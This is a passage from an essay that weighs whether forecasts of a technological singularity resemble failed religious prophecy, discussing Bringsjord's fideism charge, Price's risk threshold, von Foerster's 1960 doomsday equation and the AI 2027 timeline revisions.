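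Yudkowsky answered the same year. He had already argued, in a 2008 debate with Hanson, that the outside view works when the new case has the same causes as the old ones, as when a student who hands in essays late does so again. He did not think AI and religious prophecy shared causes. He also complained that people were using the phrase "outside view" to end conversations. They would name a reference class, announce the answer and decline to discuss whether it was the right class.

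Yudkowsky is surely right that resemblance to religion counts against a prediction only if it is relevant to whether the prediction comes true. Whatever kept angels from descending in earlier centuries has no influence on whether a program can improve another program. But a difference from failed prophecies must be relevant in the same way. Every prophet has thought his own case different, and a rule that exempted forecasters from the comparison whenever they could find a difference would exempt everyone. An observable mechanism is a good candidate for a relevant difference, because outsiders can already study machines doing machine design on a limited scale, while nobody could study a small instance of the Last Judgment. This is a reason to examine the growth claim on its merits, but it doesn't support the further claim that the universe has a destiny.

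Hanson tried to find a better class. He treated the start of farming and the start of industry as earlier jumps in the growth of the human economy. By his estimates, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by foraging, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The growth rate therefore rose about 280-fold in the first jump and 60-fold in the second. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson thought intelligent machines were a likely cause of such a jump.

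There are only two jumps in this class, which is very little to extrapolate from. Two in the last ten thousand years is one every fifty centuries, so someone who knew nothing else would put the chance of another in the coming century at about 2 per cent. Hanson's own expectation was higher, because he thought each era contained fewer doublings than people might suppose and that the industrial era had few left. But even 2 per cent is well above zero, and both jumps did bring what could fairly be called a new world.

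Taw's class consists of predictions, while Hanson's consists of events such as the rise of farming, which nobody is known to have predicted. A person can therefore consistently think that predictions of a transformed world are almost worthless as evidence and that the world is nevertheless transformed now and then. The record of failed prophecy is a good reason to ignore someone who offers only conviction, but a much weaker reason to ignore someone who presents an argument about growth rates.

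A success rate of zero does not justify a probability of zero either. The usual textbook correction is Laplace's rule of succession. If *n* similar cases have all failed, and one began with no idea of the success rate, the chance that the next case succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). A hundred failed prophecies give about 1 per cent, and a thousand give about 0.1 per cent. The rule assumes that the cases are alike, which is the point in dispute, but it shows that a sceptic who only counts failures can conclude that the probability is small. How much a small probability matters depends on what is at stake.

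No one can look back on a prediction of human extinction that came true. Anyone alive to check the record would find that every such prediction had failed, whether the forecasts had been fairly reliable or worthless. The perfect record of failure is therefore much less informative than it seems, though philosophers disagree over whether our survival is some evidence that past dangers were small.

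This reply does not help Kurzweil, because people would survive his singularity and could record that he had been right. It also does not excuse every failed forecast of doom. In 1910 some people feared that gas in the tail of Halley's comet would poison life on earth. Astronomers now know that the gas is far too thin to have done this, so humanity's survival was not luck. Examining the reasons behind a failed prediction can show whether the danger was real, which survival alone cannot show.

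### The charge of faith

Selmer Bringsjord, a logician and AI researcher, has argued that believers in the singularity are fideists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fideism* explains fideism as the view that faith is in some sense independent of reason, or even opposed to it. Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011), in *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, outlined the case, and with Paul Bello they developed it into a chapter of Eden and colleagues' collection. In outline, it runs as follows:

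1. The singularity is a weighty event that nobody has seen and that lies far off in time, like the miracles of Christian belief.
2. People can believe in such an event because of a rationalist argument, because of an empirical one, or on faith.
3. The main argument for the singularity does not meet the rationalist's standard or the empiricist's.
4. So people who believe in the singularity believe on faith.

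Bringsjord and his co-authors define the singularity narrowly, as the arrival within a century of machines vastly more intelligent than people. They leave out uploading and immortality, so their target is close to the growth claim. They say explicitly that they are not concluding that the event won't happen. Their criticism is of the believers. They say that religious thinkers have taken fideists such as Kierkegaard seriously, but they doubt that scientists and engineers should.

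Bringsjord and his co-authors examine a version of Good's argument that the philosopher David Chalmers published in 2010. Chalmers reasons that, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate halt intervenes, there will be human-level AI, then somewhat better AI, then far better AI. Bringsjord and his co-authors attack the first step. They imagine that human minds can carry out computations that no ordinary computer can, like an idealised machine that completes infinitely many steps. If that were so, and AI ran on ordinary computers, AI could never reach the human level. They conclude that the first step isn't certain.

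The claim that AI will match human intelligence isn't certain, but very few statements about the future are. The computer scientist William Rapaport, who drafted *Will AI Succeed?* as his side of a planned debate with Bringsjord, replies that only a logical or mathematical argument can show that something is not computable. No such argument about human thought has won general acceptance, so there is "no logical reason" to think that AI will never match us. Rapaport's point doesn't show that human-level AI is near, but it does suggest that the possibility Bringsjord raises should reduce one's confidence only slightly.

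A belief can fall short of proof without resting on faith. Suppose someone gives Chalmers's first step an 80 per cent chance, and each of the next two an 80 per cent chance if the one before it comes true. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. A person who says "about even" on those grounds may be badly wrong about the inputs, but a critic can say which one is wrong and why. Fideists don't argue that way. The same calculation also shows that finding each step very likely isn't enough to make the singularity nearly certain, and Bringsjord's charge better fits people who conclude that it is.

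In a reply for the same collection, Vinge observed that pure rationalism is not much use outside mathematics, and recommended that planners consider several scenarios, decide in advance what signs would indicate each, and watch for them. On the charge of faith, he wrote that some of those involved might be "somewhat fideistic" and that this was fine, since entrepreneurs with no faith would give us fewer innovations. This is a strange defence of a forecast, because an entrepreneur's optimism may be useful without making his prediction any more likely to be true.

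His advice to watch for signs has held up much better. In another chapter of Eden and colleagues' collection, Alessio Plebe and Pietro Perconti pointed out that an intelligence explosion depends on one special ability, designing algorithms. They asked how many artificial systems had shown any of it, even at an early stage, and answered, "Not one." That was a fair objection in 2012, but it is out of date now that AI systems do a growing share of the research at the leading AI companies. A believer can now cite observations for the part of the argument that Plebe and Perconti found emptiest. An explosion also depends on how strongly this work speeds up the next round of AI design, which is a separate question.

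Plebe and Perconti also argued that progress towards machine intelligence slows down, because each advance uncovers new problems that researchers must solve before going further. In a reply printed after their chapter, Yudkowsky appeals to the history of the human brain. Evolution took far less time to get from *Australopithecus* to us than from the first brains to *Australopithecus*, and he infers that returns to intelligence have not been shrinking. Natural selection may be a poor guide to progress in a research laboratory, and Yudkowsky moves quickly from increasing returns to an explosion. But his argument rests on fossil evidence, so someone with a better account of that evidence could correct him.

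Bringsjord's most useful criticism has little to do with faith. In a 2022 interview, Mind Matters' *Transcript 218 Selmer Bringsjord*, he called predictions based on the speed of computers "some kind of hardware fetish". The hard part, he said, is to find out which processes to run and to describe them rigorously. Faster chips alone do not solve that problem. This is a valid objection to Kurzweil's extrapolations, whether or not supporters of the singularity use religious language.

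Proudfoot's version of the charge targets software immortality, where it is much stronger. Kurzweil holds that a person is a pattern of information that persists through time, so a person survives death if their pattern runs on a computer afterward. Proudfoot asks what happens if technicians make two copies. If the dead person is identical to both, then by ordinary logic the copies are identical to each other. Yet one might be living on the internet while the other explores a distant star in a robot body. Kurzweil admits part of the difficulty when he says that a copy made during his lifetime would not be him, but he still writes that "my personal philosophy remains based on patternism". Proudfoot compares this with Voltaire's description of faith as believing what appears false to our understanding.

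She finds a second instance in Kurzweil's treatment of consciousness. He says that no objective test can establish that a machine is conscious. He would accept that a machine was conscious if it seemed so, but he calls this a philosophical position, not a scientific one. An upload with no experiences would hardly count as survival, so the promise of eternal life depends on a belief that, by his own account, cannot be proved scientifically.

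Heylighen calls Proudfoot's puzzles about copies "analytic nitpicking". He says that the everyday idea of a person is vague, and that continuity makes him the same man he was forty years ago, although nearly everything about him has changed. He thinks someone could in principle stay alive by replacing body parts one at a time with electronics. However, he agrees that a reconstruction made decades after a person's death would lack this continuity, so he gives up the resurrection that Moravec and Kurzweil look forward to. Proudfoot's argument therefore seriously weakens a promise of salvation, but it doesn't affect the growth claim, because machines could design better machines whether or not any human ever survived as software.

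### What a religious tone is worth as evidence

A reader may have no time to study any of this and may still notice that people who talk about the singularity often sound like preachers. It is reasonable to ask how much that should count. Bayes's rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer once the reader supplies two estimates:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if the claim is false)

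Suppose a reader gives an intelligence explosion this century a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then notices that the claim's advocates sound religious. Suppose the reader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that they would sound this way if the claim were false, and a 40 per cent chance if it were true. The reader should then multiply the odds by 40/80, or one half. The odds become 1 to 18, and the probability falls to 1 in 19, or about 5 per cent.

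Counting cases gives the same result. Imagine 1,000 claims like this one, of which 100 are true and 900 are false. Religious-sounding people advocate 40 of the true claims and 720 of the false ones. Of the 760 claims they advocate, 40 are true, which is again about 5 per cent.

If the advocates would sound religious whether or not the claim is true, their tone is not evidence for or against it. The likelihood ratio is one, so the odds stay at 1 to 9.

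Each assumption has some support. A claim without good evidence has to attract followers in some other way, and hope and terror are effective. But a real change on this scale would also inspire both. The first atomic bomb worked, and it too attracted religious language. The scientists who built it named its test Trinity, and their leader, Robert Oppenheimer, later said that the explosion had brought to mind a line of Hindu scripture. To estimate the fraction properly, someone would need to collect many old forecasts about technology, rate their language without knowing how they turned out, and then compare the true ones with the false. Until then, "twice as likely" is only an illustration, and a reader could just as reasonably choose one and a half times or three.

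The method is easy to misuse. A reader who halved the odds again for each new article in the same style would go from 1:9 to 1:9,216 after ten articles. But journalists and enthusiasts copy one another's phrases, so ten articles may contain hardly more evidence than one. The tone is also only a clue to whether the reasoning is careless, so it loses most of its value once the reader has examined the argument itself. Finally, the language may bear on one claim and not another. Religious talk about living forever may be a fair warning about promises of immortality, but the forecast about AI research came from different people who used no such language.

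### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He therefore thinks a sceptic who has brought the estimate down to 5 per cent would be wrong to conclude that the subject does not deserve serious attention.

If a precaution costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability of the loss is greater than *C*/*L*. The larger the loss, the lower this threshold. Price draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, who points out that institutions already set their standards of proof this way. Emergency room doctors test many people with healthy hearts because sending home one person who is having a heart attack is so much worse than testing a healthy one. Criminal courts make the opposite trade-off, letting some guilty people go to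 avoid convicting innocent people.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Roger Boisjoly and other engineers at Thiokol, the firm that supplied the rubber seals in the booster rockets, had warned that the seals might fail in cold weather. The night before the launch, with freezing weather expected, they argued for a delay. A NASA manager replied, "My God, Thiokol. When do you want me to launch—next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. NASA's management had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophe, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted afterwards estimated the risk at about 1 in 100.

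Price wants a stricter safety standard than the shuttle's for a technology that might endanger everyone, and he proposes using that of commercial aviation. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes three serious accidents a year, which works out to roughly one accident per 12 million flights. He rounds this to one in 10 million and offers it as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

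The 5 per cent from the Bayesian example is far from this limit. If an intelligence explosion has a 5 per cent chance of happening, and a one in ten chance of killing everyone if it does, the risk of extinction is about 0.5 per cent, some 50,000 times Price's figure. To reach his figure by discounting for tone alone, a reader would have to believe that religious-sounding advocacy is over 100,000 times as likely when the claim is false as when it is true. Counting failed prophecies would not lower the risk that far either, since by Laplace's rule a thousand failures still leave a chance of about one in a thousand that the next prophecy comes true. A resemblance to religion might reasonably persuade somebody that a singularity is improbable, but it can't plausibly make the risk small enough to ignore.

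Price's benchmark has weaknesses. A chance per flight is not the same kind of quantity as a chance that covers a whole technology over a century, and nobody could show that any major new technology was safe to one part in 10 million. Taking a risk seriously can also mean anything from researching it to banning the technology, and in the formula above *C* is small for research but may be enormous for a ban on a useful technology. Price's principle therefore makes a very strong case for studying the risk, but anyone who wants to halt AI development needs further arguments about how large *C* would be and whether a halt would work.

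### The quarrel with *Nature*

Price was responding to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature*. Its headline, as he quotes it, was a call to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors called stories of existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and contrasted them with "serious discussion about actual risks". They also suggested that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation. About a week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who said such fears "sound closer to a religion than research".

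Price and Connelly (2023) replied within weeks in *Nature and the Machines*. They thought it absurd to assume that people cannot worry about present and future harms at once, and said the two are often connected. For example, if addictive apps are damaging people's mental health, society will be less able to deal with any other threat. They objected more strongly that *Nature*'s editors had dismissed a warning from some of the field's leading scientists without assembling comparable expertise on the other side, which they called "inappropriate and irresponsible". By 2024 Price was calling such dismissiveness "little short of reckless", though he added that *Nature* was not uniquely at fault and that he was taking no side on whether the danger is real.

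Price and Connelly have a stake in the matter, since both have held senior posts at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. But Price advises disregarding attacks on people's motives unless they affect the credibility of what is said, and that advice should apply to him and to the editors. His reply works well against the view that the risk is too speculative to deserve discussion. It works less well against the complaint that dramatic talk does harm, because a person could accept that the risk is real and still think that talk of doomsday crowds out more urgent problems. Whether it does depends on how audiences react, which researchers can test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran survey experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, and found no such distraction.

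Price also relies heavily on experts. He cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who gave the BBC's Reith Lectures in 2021, as proof that the worried are "not fringe figures". An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *red teaming existential risk from ai*, objects that experts are poor guides here. It cites Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, for the claims that specialists consistently overestimate dangers from their own field and that forecasts quickly lose accuracy as they reach further ahead. Price's example of *Challenger* does little to answer this, because he chose it knowing that the engineers had been right, and engineers whose warnings came to nothing are forgotten. But specialists would have to exaggerate enormously for a reported risk of several per cent to be only one in 10 million. And if long-range forecasts are unreliable, confident forecasts that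 nothing will go wrong are unreliable too.

### Pascal's mugging

If tiny probabilities matter whenever the stakes are high enough, it seems anyone can demand anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In a 2009 dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises the reward until even a tiny chance of getting it has a higher expected value than the money in the wallet.

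The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. If people worried about AI only because an unlimited loss would matter however unlikely it was, they would be reasoning much as Pascal did about heaven. This comparison with religion is more serious than the earlier one.

Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but gives two answers to it. The first is that, in practice, people have to rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm, and a mugger in the street lacks that expertise. The second, which he considers more important, is that the objection is "not really relevant" to AI at present, because the probabilities of disaster that people claim are very far from tiny. He cites a 2021 survey, but its respondents worked on the long-term risks of AI, and people who think those risks are negligible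 seldom choose that career. But his answer does not depend on the respondents' figures being right. Even a sceptic who divided a claimed risk of 10 per cent by a hundred would be left with one in a thousand, and people insure their houses against less likely events.

The low bar for taking a disaster seriously has to apply to every disaster, including any that advanced AI might help to prevent. If AI could stop a pandemic that would otherwise kill billions, then a long delay in building it is also risky, and under Price's principle, that risk can't be ignored either. Pascal's wager has a similar flaw, since a different god might punish people for believing on those terms. Because both dangers are enormous, choosing between them requires estimates of how likely each one is and how much a given policy would change the odds.

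## Predicted dates and what happens when they pass

A predicted date looks much easier to check than a probability, because an event rated at 10 per cent can happen or not without proving the forecaster wrong. One famous predicted date appeared in *Science* in 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, wrote that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is a little over 8 billion. Their equation is still worth working through because it describes one form an intelligence explosion could take, and because it predicted population well for about thirty years before it failed.

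### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets crowded, as fruit flies do in a milk bottle. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, proposed the reverse for human beings. People can communicate and cooperate against nature, so a larger population might be better at keeping its members alive. In that case the growth rate per person would rise with the number of people, *N*. They wrote the rate per person as *a*₀*N*^(1/*k*), so the population as a whole grows at the rate

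d*N*/d*t* = *a*₀*N*^(1 + 1/*k*)

They fitted this to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to the 1950s, and obtained

*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The curve typically missed the historical estimates by about 7 per cent, which is very close for two thousand years of patchy records.

Rounding the exponent to 1 makes it easier to see why the population, *N*, becomes infinite. Then 1/*N* equals the time remaining divided by a constant, so it falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero on a definite date. When 1/*N* is zero, *N* is infinite. Under exponential growth, by contrast, 1/*N* halves in every doubling period and never reaches zero.

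Doubling times lead to the same result. A population that grows exponentially always takes equally long to double, so infinitely many doublings would take for ever. On von Foerster's curve the population doubles whenever the remaining time halves. Starting 64 years before the end, the doublings take 32 years, then 16, 8, 4 and so on, and infinitely many of them fit into 64 years. (The paper gives the doubling time as 0.445 of the time remaining, but its own general formula yields 0.503.)

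A much weaker feedback would also produce a date. If the growth rate per person rose only with the tenth root of the population, each doubling would take about 93 per cent as long as the one before, and all the doublings together would take about fifteen times as long as the first. Likewise, anyone who thinks that more intelligent machines would raise the *percentage* rate at which machine intelligence grows, by a rule like this one and without limit, must also accept that it would become infinite at a finite date. But nothing real becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out must take over by that date at the latest.

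The table compares the formula's values for 1 January of each year with rounded estimates of the actual population.

| Year | Formula | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 7% too low |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.4 billion | 10% too low |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 12% too high |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 3.4 times the actual figure |

For the first three decades, the actual population ran slightly ahead of the curve. The systems scientist Stuart Umpleby checked it in "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", published in 1987. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern says the population stopped running ahead around 1993, halfway to the predicted date.

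### The margin and the birthday

The fitted date was 2026.87, give or take 5.5 years, or between May 2021 and May 2032. The figure corresponds to the middle of November 2026, but the data were not precise enough to identify a particular month or day. The *New York Times* reported at the time that von Foerster had looked near the centre of the range and found that "a Friday the Thirteenth would fall conveniently", according to a report from *Science* excerpted in Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026). November 13 was also his birthday. The population biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek*, "It was a joke," in an interview reported by Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

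Even if the date is moved to May 2032, the end of the equation's margin, and the other constants are left alone, the equation still gives 14.8 billion people in 2020, nearly twice the real number. Because it specified a population for every year, people could see that it had failed long before the predicted doomsday.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" contains several hints that its prediction was not expected to be taken literally. It runs the curve backwards to find the date of "Adam", when the population was one, and gets about 200 billion years ago, a span far longer than any estimate of the age of the universe. The subtitle says the population will approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown" for two millennia. The closing pages propose a "peoplo-stat" to hold the population steady and mention taxes on families with more than two children.

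Luis Rocha, a complex-systems researcher who discussed the "doomsday" paper with von Foerster, goes further in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026). He says von Foerster wanted to show that extrapolating from a fixed model is hopeless when people can respond to their situation, and also to urge them to respond. That may be a little generous, since von Foerster's paper presents a serious hypothesis and a careful fit, and claims to be able to predict doomsday "within approximately 10 years". But the paper also recommends controlling population growth, which would make no sense if von Foerster thought the growth was certain to continue.

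### Why the fit failed

Von Foerster's critics were right that his formula would fail but wrong about when. Demographers pointed out that a population cannot double in less than the nine months of a pregnancy. The formula implies no doubling that fast until 2025, so they showed only that it would fail by then. The public health expert Harold Dorn predicted in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability", but his own forecast proved unreliable sooner than von Foerster's.

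The annual growth rate peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, and the world's birth rate has since fallen by about half. Cohen argues that the model went wrong because von Foerster did not allow for people choosing to have fewer children. *End of the world in 2026?*, a post that tests the model against later data, instead attributes the error to the lack of any limit on resources. Cohen's explanation fits better, because birth rates have fallen very low in rich countries with plenty of food. The post also identifies a more serious problem, which is that the model still fits reasonably well with *k* set to 1.17 and doomsday moved to around 2100, more than seventy years later.

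The historical pattern seems to have been real. The physicist Victor Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, re-examined the claim with data up to 2023 and found that population growth did take this form from about 1700, with an extrapolated singularity in 2030. The mistake was to assume that the pattern's causes would persist. The economist Javier Birchenall, in *Science*'s anniversary commentary, called the equation's failure a cautionary tale about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances".

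Some people who expect rapid AI progress draw a different lesson. In *1960*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) read the equation as a loop in which more people produce more technology, which supports more people. On his account, the loop broke when richer societies stopped turning their gains into more children, and AI might restart it by turning money into researchers. This is a good reason to reconsider the loop, but it should also make forecasters cautious. The population loop broke at a step that the modellers had not thought to question, and the AI loop depends on several other things, such as the supply of chips and how long experiments take.

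### How the press told it

The earliest coverage was among the best. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) told readers that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention for birth control. It also distinguished him from a mystic who has "undergone some shattering revelation", since he had offered equations. (The article closed by noting that he was the father of three.)

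By 2026, news reports often left out the condition. In January, LADbible's *Chilling mathematical equation predicted 'exact date' world will end* (2026) told readers that, according to the researchers, they had 308 days left to live. It also mentioned the prophecies of Baba Vanga and Nostradamus. In the week of the predicted date, *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (Newkey-Burden, 2026) opened by asking whether readers had heard that the world was ending on Friday. Gibbs began her *Newsweek* article with "Doomsday is here", though she then explained the margin of error and the birthday.

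MacEachern told *Newsweek* that most readers were likely to get lost in the mathematics, and that the theatrical date "pulled the analysis along with it". He is probably right that few people would remember the paper without the date. But people repeated the date without the paper's "if", much as they quoted I. J. Good without his condition that the last invention be docile.

### Dates for the singularity

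People have also set dates for a technological singularity, or for the machines expected to bring one about. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal to human thought and expected what Fisher and Severini quote as "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Ray Kurzweil gives 2029 for a machine that can pass as human in conversation and 2045 for the singularity, and people often confuse the two dates.

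| Forecaster and year of birth | Forecast made | Predicted date | Forecaster's age by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, 1838 | 1909 | By 2025 | 187 |
| I. J. Good, 1916 | 1965 | By 2000 | 84 |
| Vernor Vinge, 1944 | 1993 | 2005–2030 | 61–86 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1948 | 1999 | 2029 | 81 |
| Ray Kurzweil, 1948 | 2005 | 2045 | 97 |

The dates that Adams and Good gave have passed without the events they predicted. Vinge, who died in 2024, gave a range that ends four years from now.

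The last column is relevant to the Maes–Garreau claim, a well-known suspicion that people predict a wonderful technology for just before they die, in time to benefit from it. In the 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds, and noticed that the dates tended to fall around the forecaster's seventieth birthday. The journalist Joel Garreau observed something similar, and Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, named the pattern after both of them in 2007. If true, the claim would be direct evidence that forecasters were basing their dates on their wishes, which the argument from the fear of death lacked.

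In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the claim that people tend to predict human-level AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. From a collection of 257 predictions about AI, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level machines and compared each date with the forecaster's estimated life expectancy. The dates did not cluster near the end of the forecasters' lives, but more than a third fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made.

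This habit may explain what Maes noticed. A 50-year-old forecaster who says "twenty years" has named the year he turns 70, whatever he feels about death. If forecasters choose dates in the hope of being saved, older ones should predict shorter waits, since a 75-year-old would need AI within about ten years. If they are only following custom, a 75-year-old will still say twenty. Armstrong and Sotala's result counts against the hope of being saved as an explanation for predictions of human-level AI. But Maes was asking about uploading, where the personal stake is much greater, so her suspicion may hold for some promises of immortality. Kurzweil's 2045 would fit it if he expected to live to 97, but Adams could not have hoped to live until 2025.

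Predictions that put the wait at about twenty years deserve very little weight. People have been making them since the 1950s, so many of those people must have relied on custom or guesswork instead of information about AI.

### When prophecy fails

When a predicted date passes, critics often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived in the Chicago suburbs and believed that beings on other planets sent her messages. According to these messages, a flood would destroy much of the continent on 21 December 1954, and a flying saucer would rescue the faithful beforehand. The psychologists and their hired observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

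In the book's account, the members waited through the night for a saucer that never came. Shortly before dawn, Martin received a message that their group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been avoiding reporters then telephoned the newspapers themselves. Festinger and his co-authors attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Members who had given up jobs and possessions could not easily admit a mistake, and winning converts would reassure them that they had been right.

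In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used previously sealed archive material to challenge the claim, long taught to students, that a failed prophecy strengthens belief. Kelly found that the group had been seeking converts well before the flood was due, and that afterwards it soon broke up and stopped recruiting. He also found that the observers had interfered badly. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority and later admitted helping to bring about the events of the final night. If so, the psychologists partly created the behaviour they reported.

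Kelly's criticism applies to this case. It does not refute the whole theory of dissonance, which psychologists have also studied in the laboratory, or show that believers always give up. Martin went on receiving messages for decades under the name Sister Thedra. Reinterpretation is better documented in other cases, such as that of the American preacher William Miller, whose followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. Many left the movement when he did not, but some of the founders of the Seventh-day Adventist Church concluded that the date had been correct and that Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven, which nobody could observe.

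People sometimes make excuses for a failed prophecy, but not always. A critic who sees an AI forecaster change a date has to look at what changed and why, because citing Festinger isn't enough to show that the forecaster is making excuses.

### The revisions of *AI 2027*

The best-documented recent case is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and his co-authors imagined in detail how AI companies might automate their own research during 2027 and reach superintelligence. They said that 2027 was only the most likely single year, although the title suggests a firm date. Astral Codex Ten's announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

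The most likely year for an event can be far from the median, the date by which the event has an even chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance, 2028 a 15 per cent chance, 2029 a 12 per cent chance and 2030 a 10 per cent chance, with the rest spread over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chances do not add up to half until 2030. Several newspapers reported in early 2026 that the authors had postponed the end of humanity, but they were comparing the old most likely year with a new median, so part of the apparent delay came from switching measures.

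There was also a real delay. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind the scenario, lists the median forecasts that Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland had given for artificial general intelligence over the years. Some of the early figures were reconstructed from other statements.

| When | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
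|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 by December | 2050 in July |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The predicted dates then began to move earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for a fully automated programmer from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the group reminded readers that it had promised to update "in both directions". An update in August moved the dates slightly earlier. By then Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, gave an even chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. The term means, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the best human researchers without any AI.

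Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Their main reason was a report in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about 1.9 times its earlier rate and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so the forecasters took AI to be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent.

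A result that was so unlikely under a model is a reason to think that the model was wrong, as the authors admit in listing possible causes, but it is also a reason to check the measurement. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an account from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, and that the public version of the report omits the evidence for ruling out growth in computing power as the cause. At 1.1, the same 80 per cent would leave a speed-up from AI of only 8 per cent. Most of the group's change of mind may be justified, but much of it depends on one company's data and on a figure that METR calls a guess.

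The group has also published a scenario called *AI 2040*. According to Axios' *First look*, the group would like governments to delay superintelligence until 2040. A hurried reader could easily mistake this recommendation for another postponement of the predicted date, but it could not fail in the way that a forecast can.

Other commentators also brought their expectations forward after METR's report, though *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a survey of the reactions, includes a section on the many sceptics. The day after the November update, the blogger Alex Wennerberg opened *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (2026) with the sentence "The AI prophets of doom have updated their timelines." He said he would not evaluate whether the predictions were true. His opening works as mockery because prophets revise their dates, though engineers and demographers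 also revise theirs.

### Telling an update from an excuse

Honest forecasters and prophets who make excuses both change their dates, so a change of date alone shows very little. A more useful test is whether the forecaster said beforehand what would count as progress. Von Foerster's formula gave a population figure for every year, and census data showed by the early 2000s that it was failing. Martin's flood had no earlier stage that anyone could measure. *AI 2027* contains many intermediate predictions, including ones about test scores, company revenues and the size of data centres.

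Such predictions are informative only if people with different expectations make different ones, and to some extent they do. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores on near-term tests than those who expected it later. But some people may expect a long wait because they think the tests measure the wrong thing. High scores wouldn't refute that view, so people who hold it should say what evidence would.

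A forecaster may have good reasons to replace an indicator. In their August revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) stopped relying solely on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, partly because nobody knows what length would amount to a fully automated programmer. They added the speed-up that AI gives to programmers and the revenue of AI companies, and they explained the change before the next results came in, as forecasters should. Three months later, however, a different measurement changed their forecast most. This shift is easier to defend because their August model had already put a probability on that quantity, and the result counted against the model.

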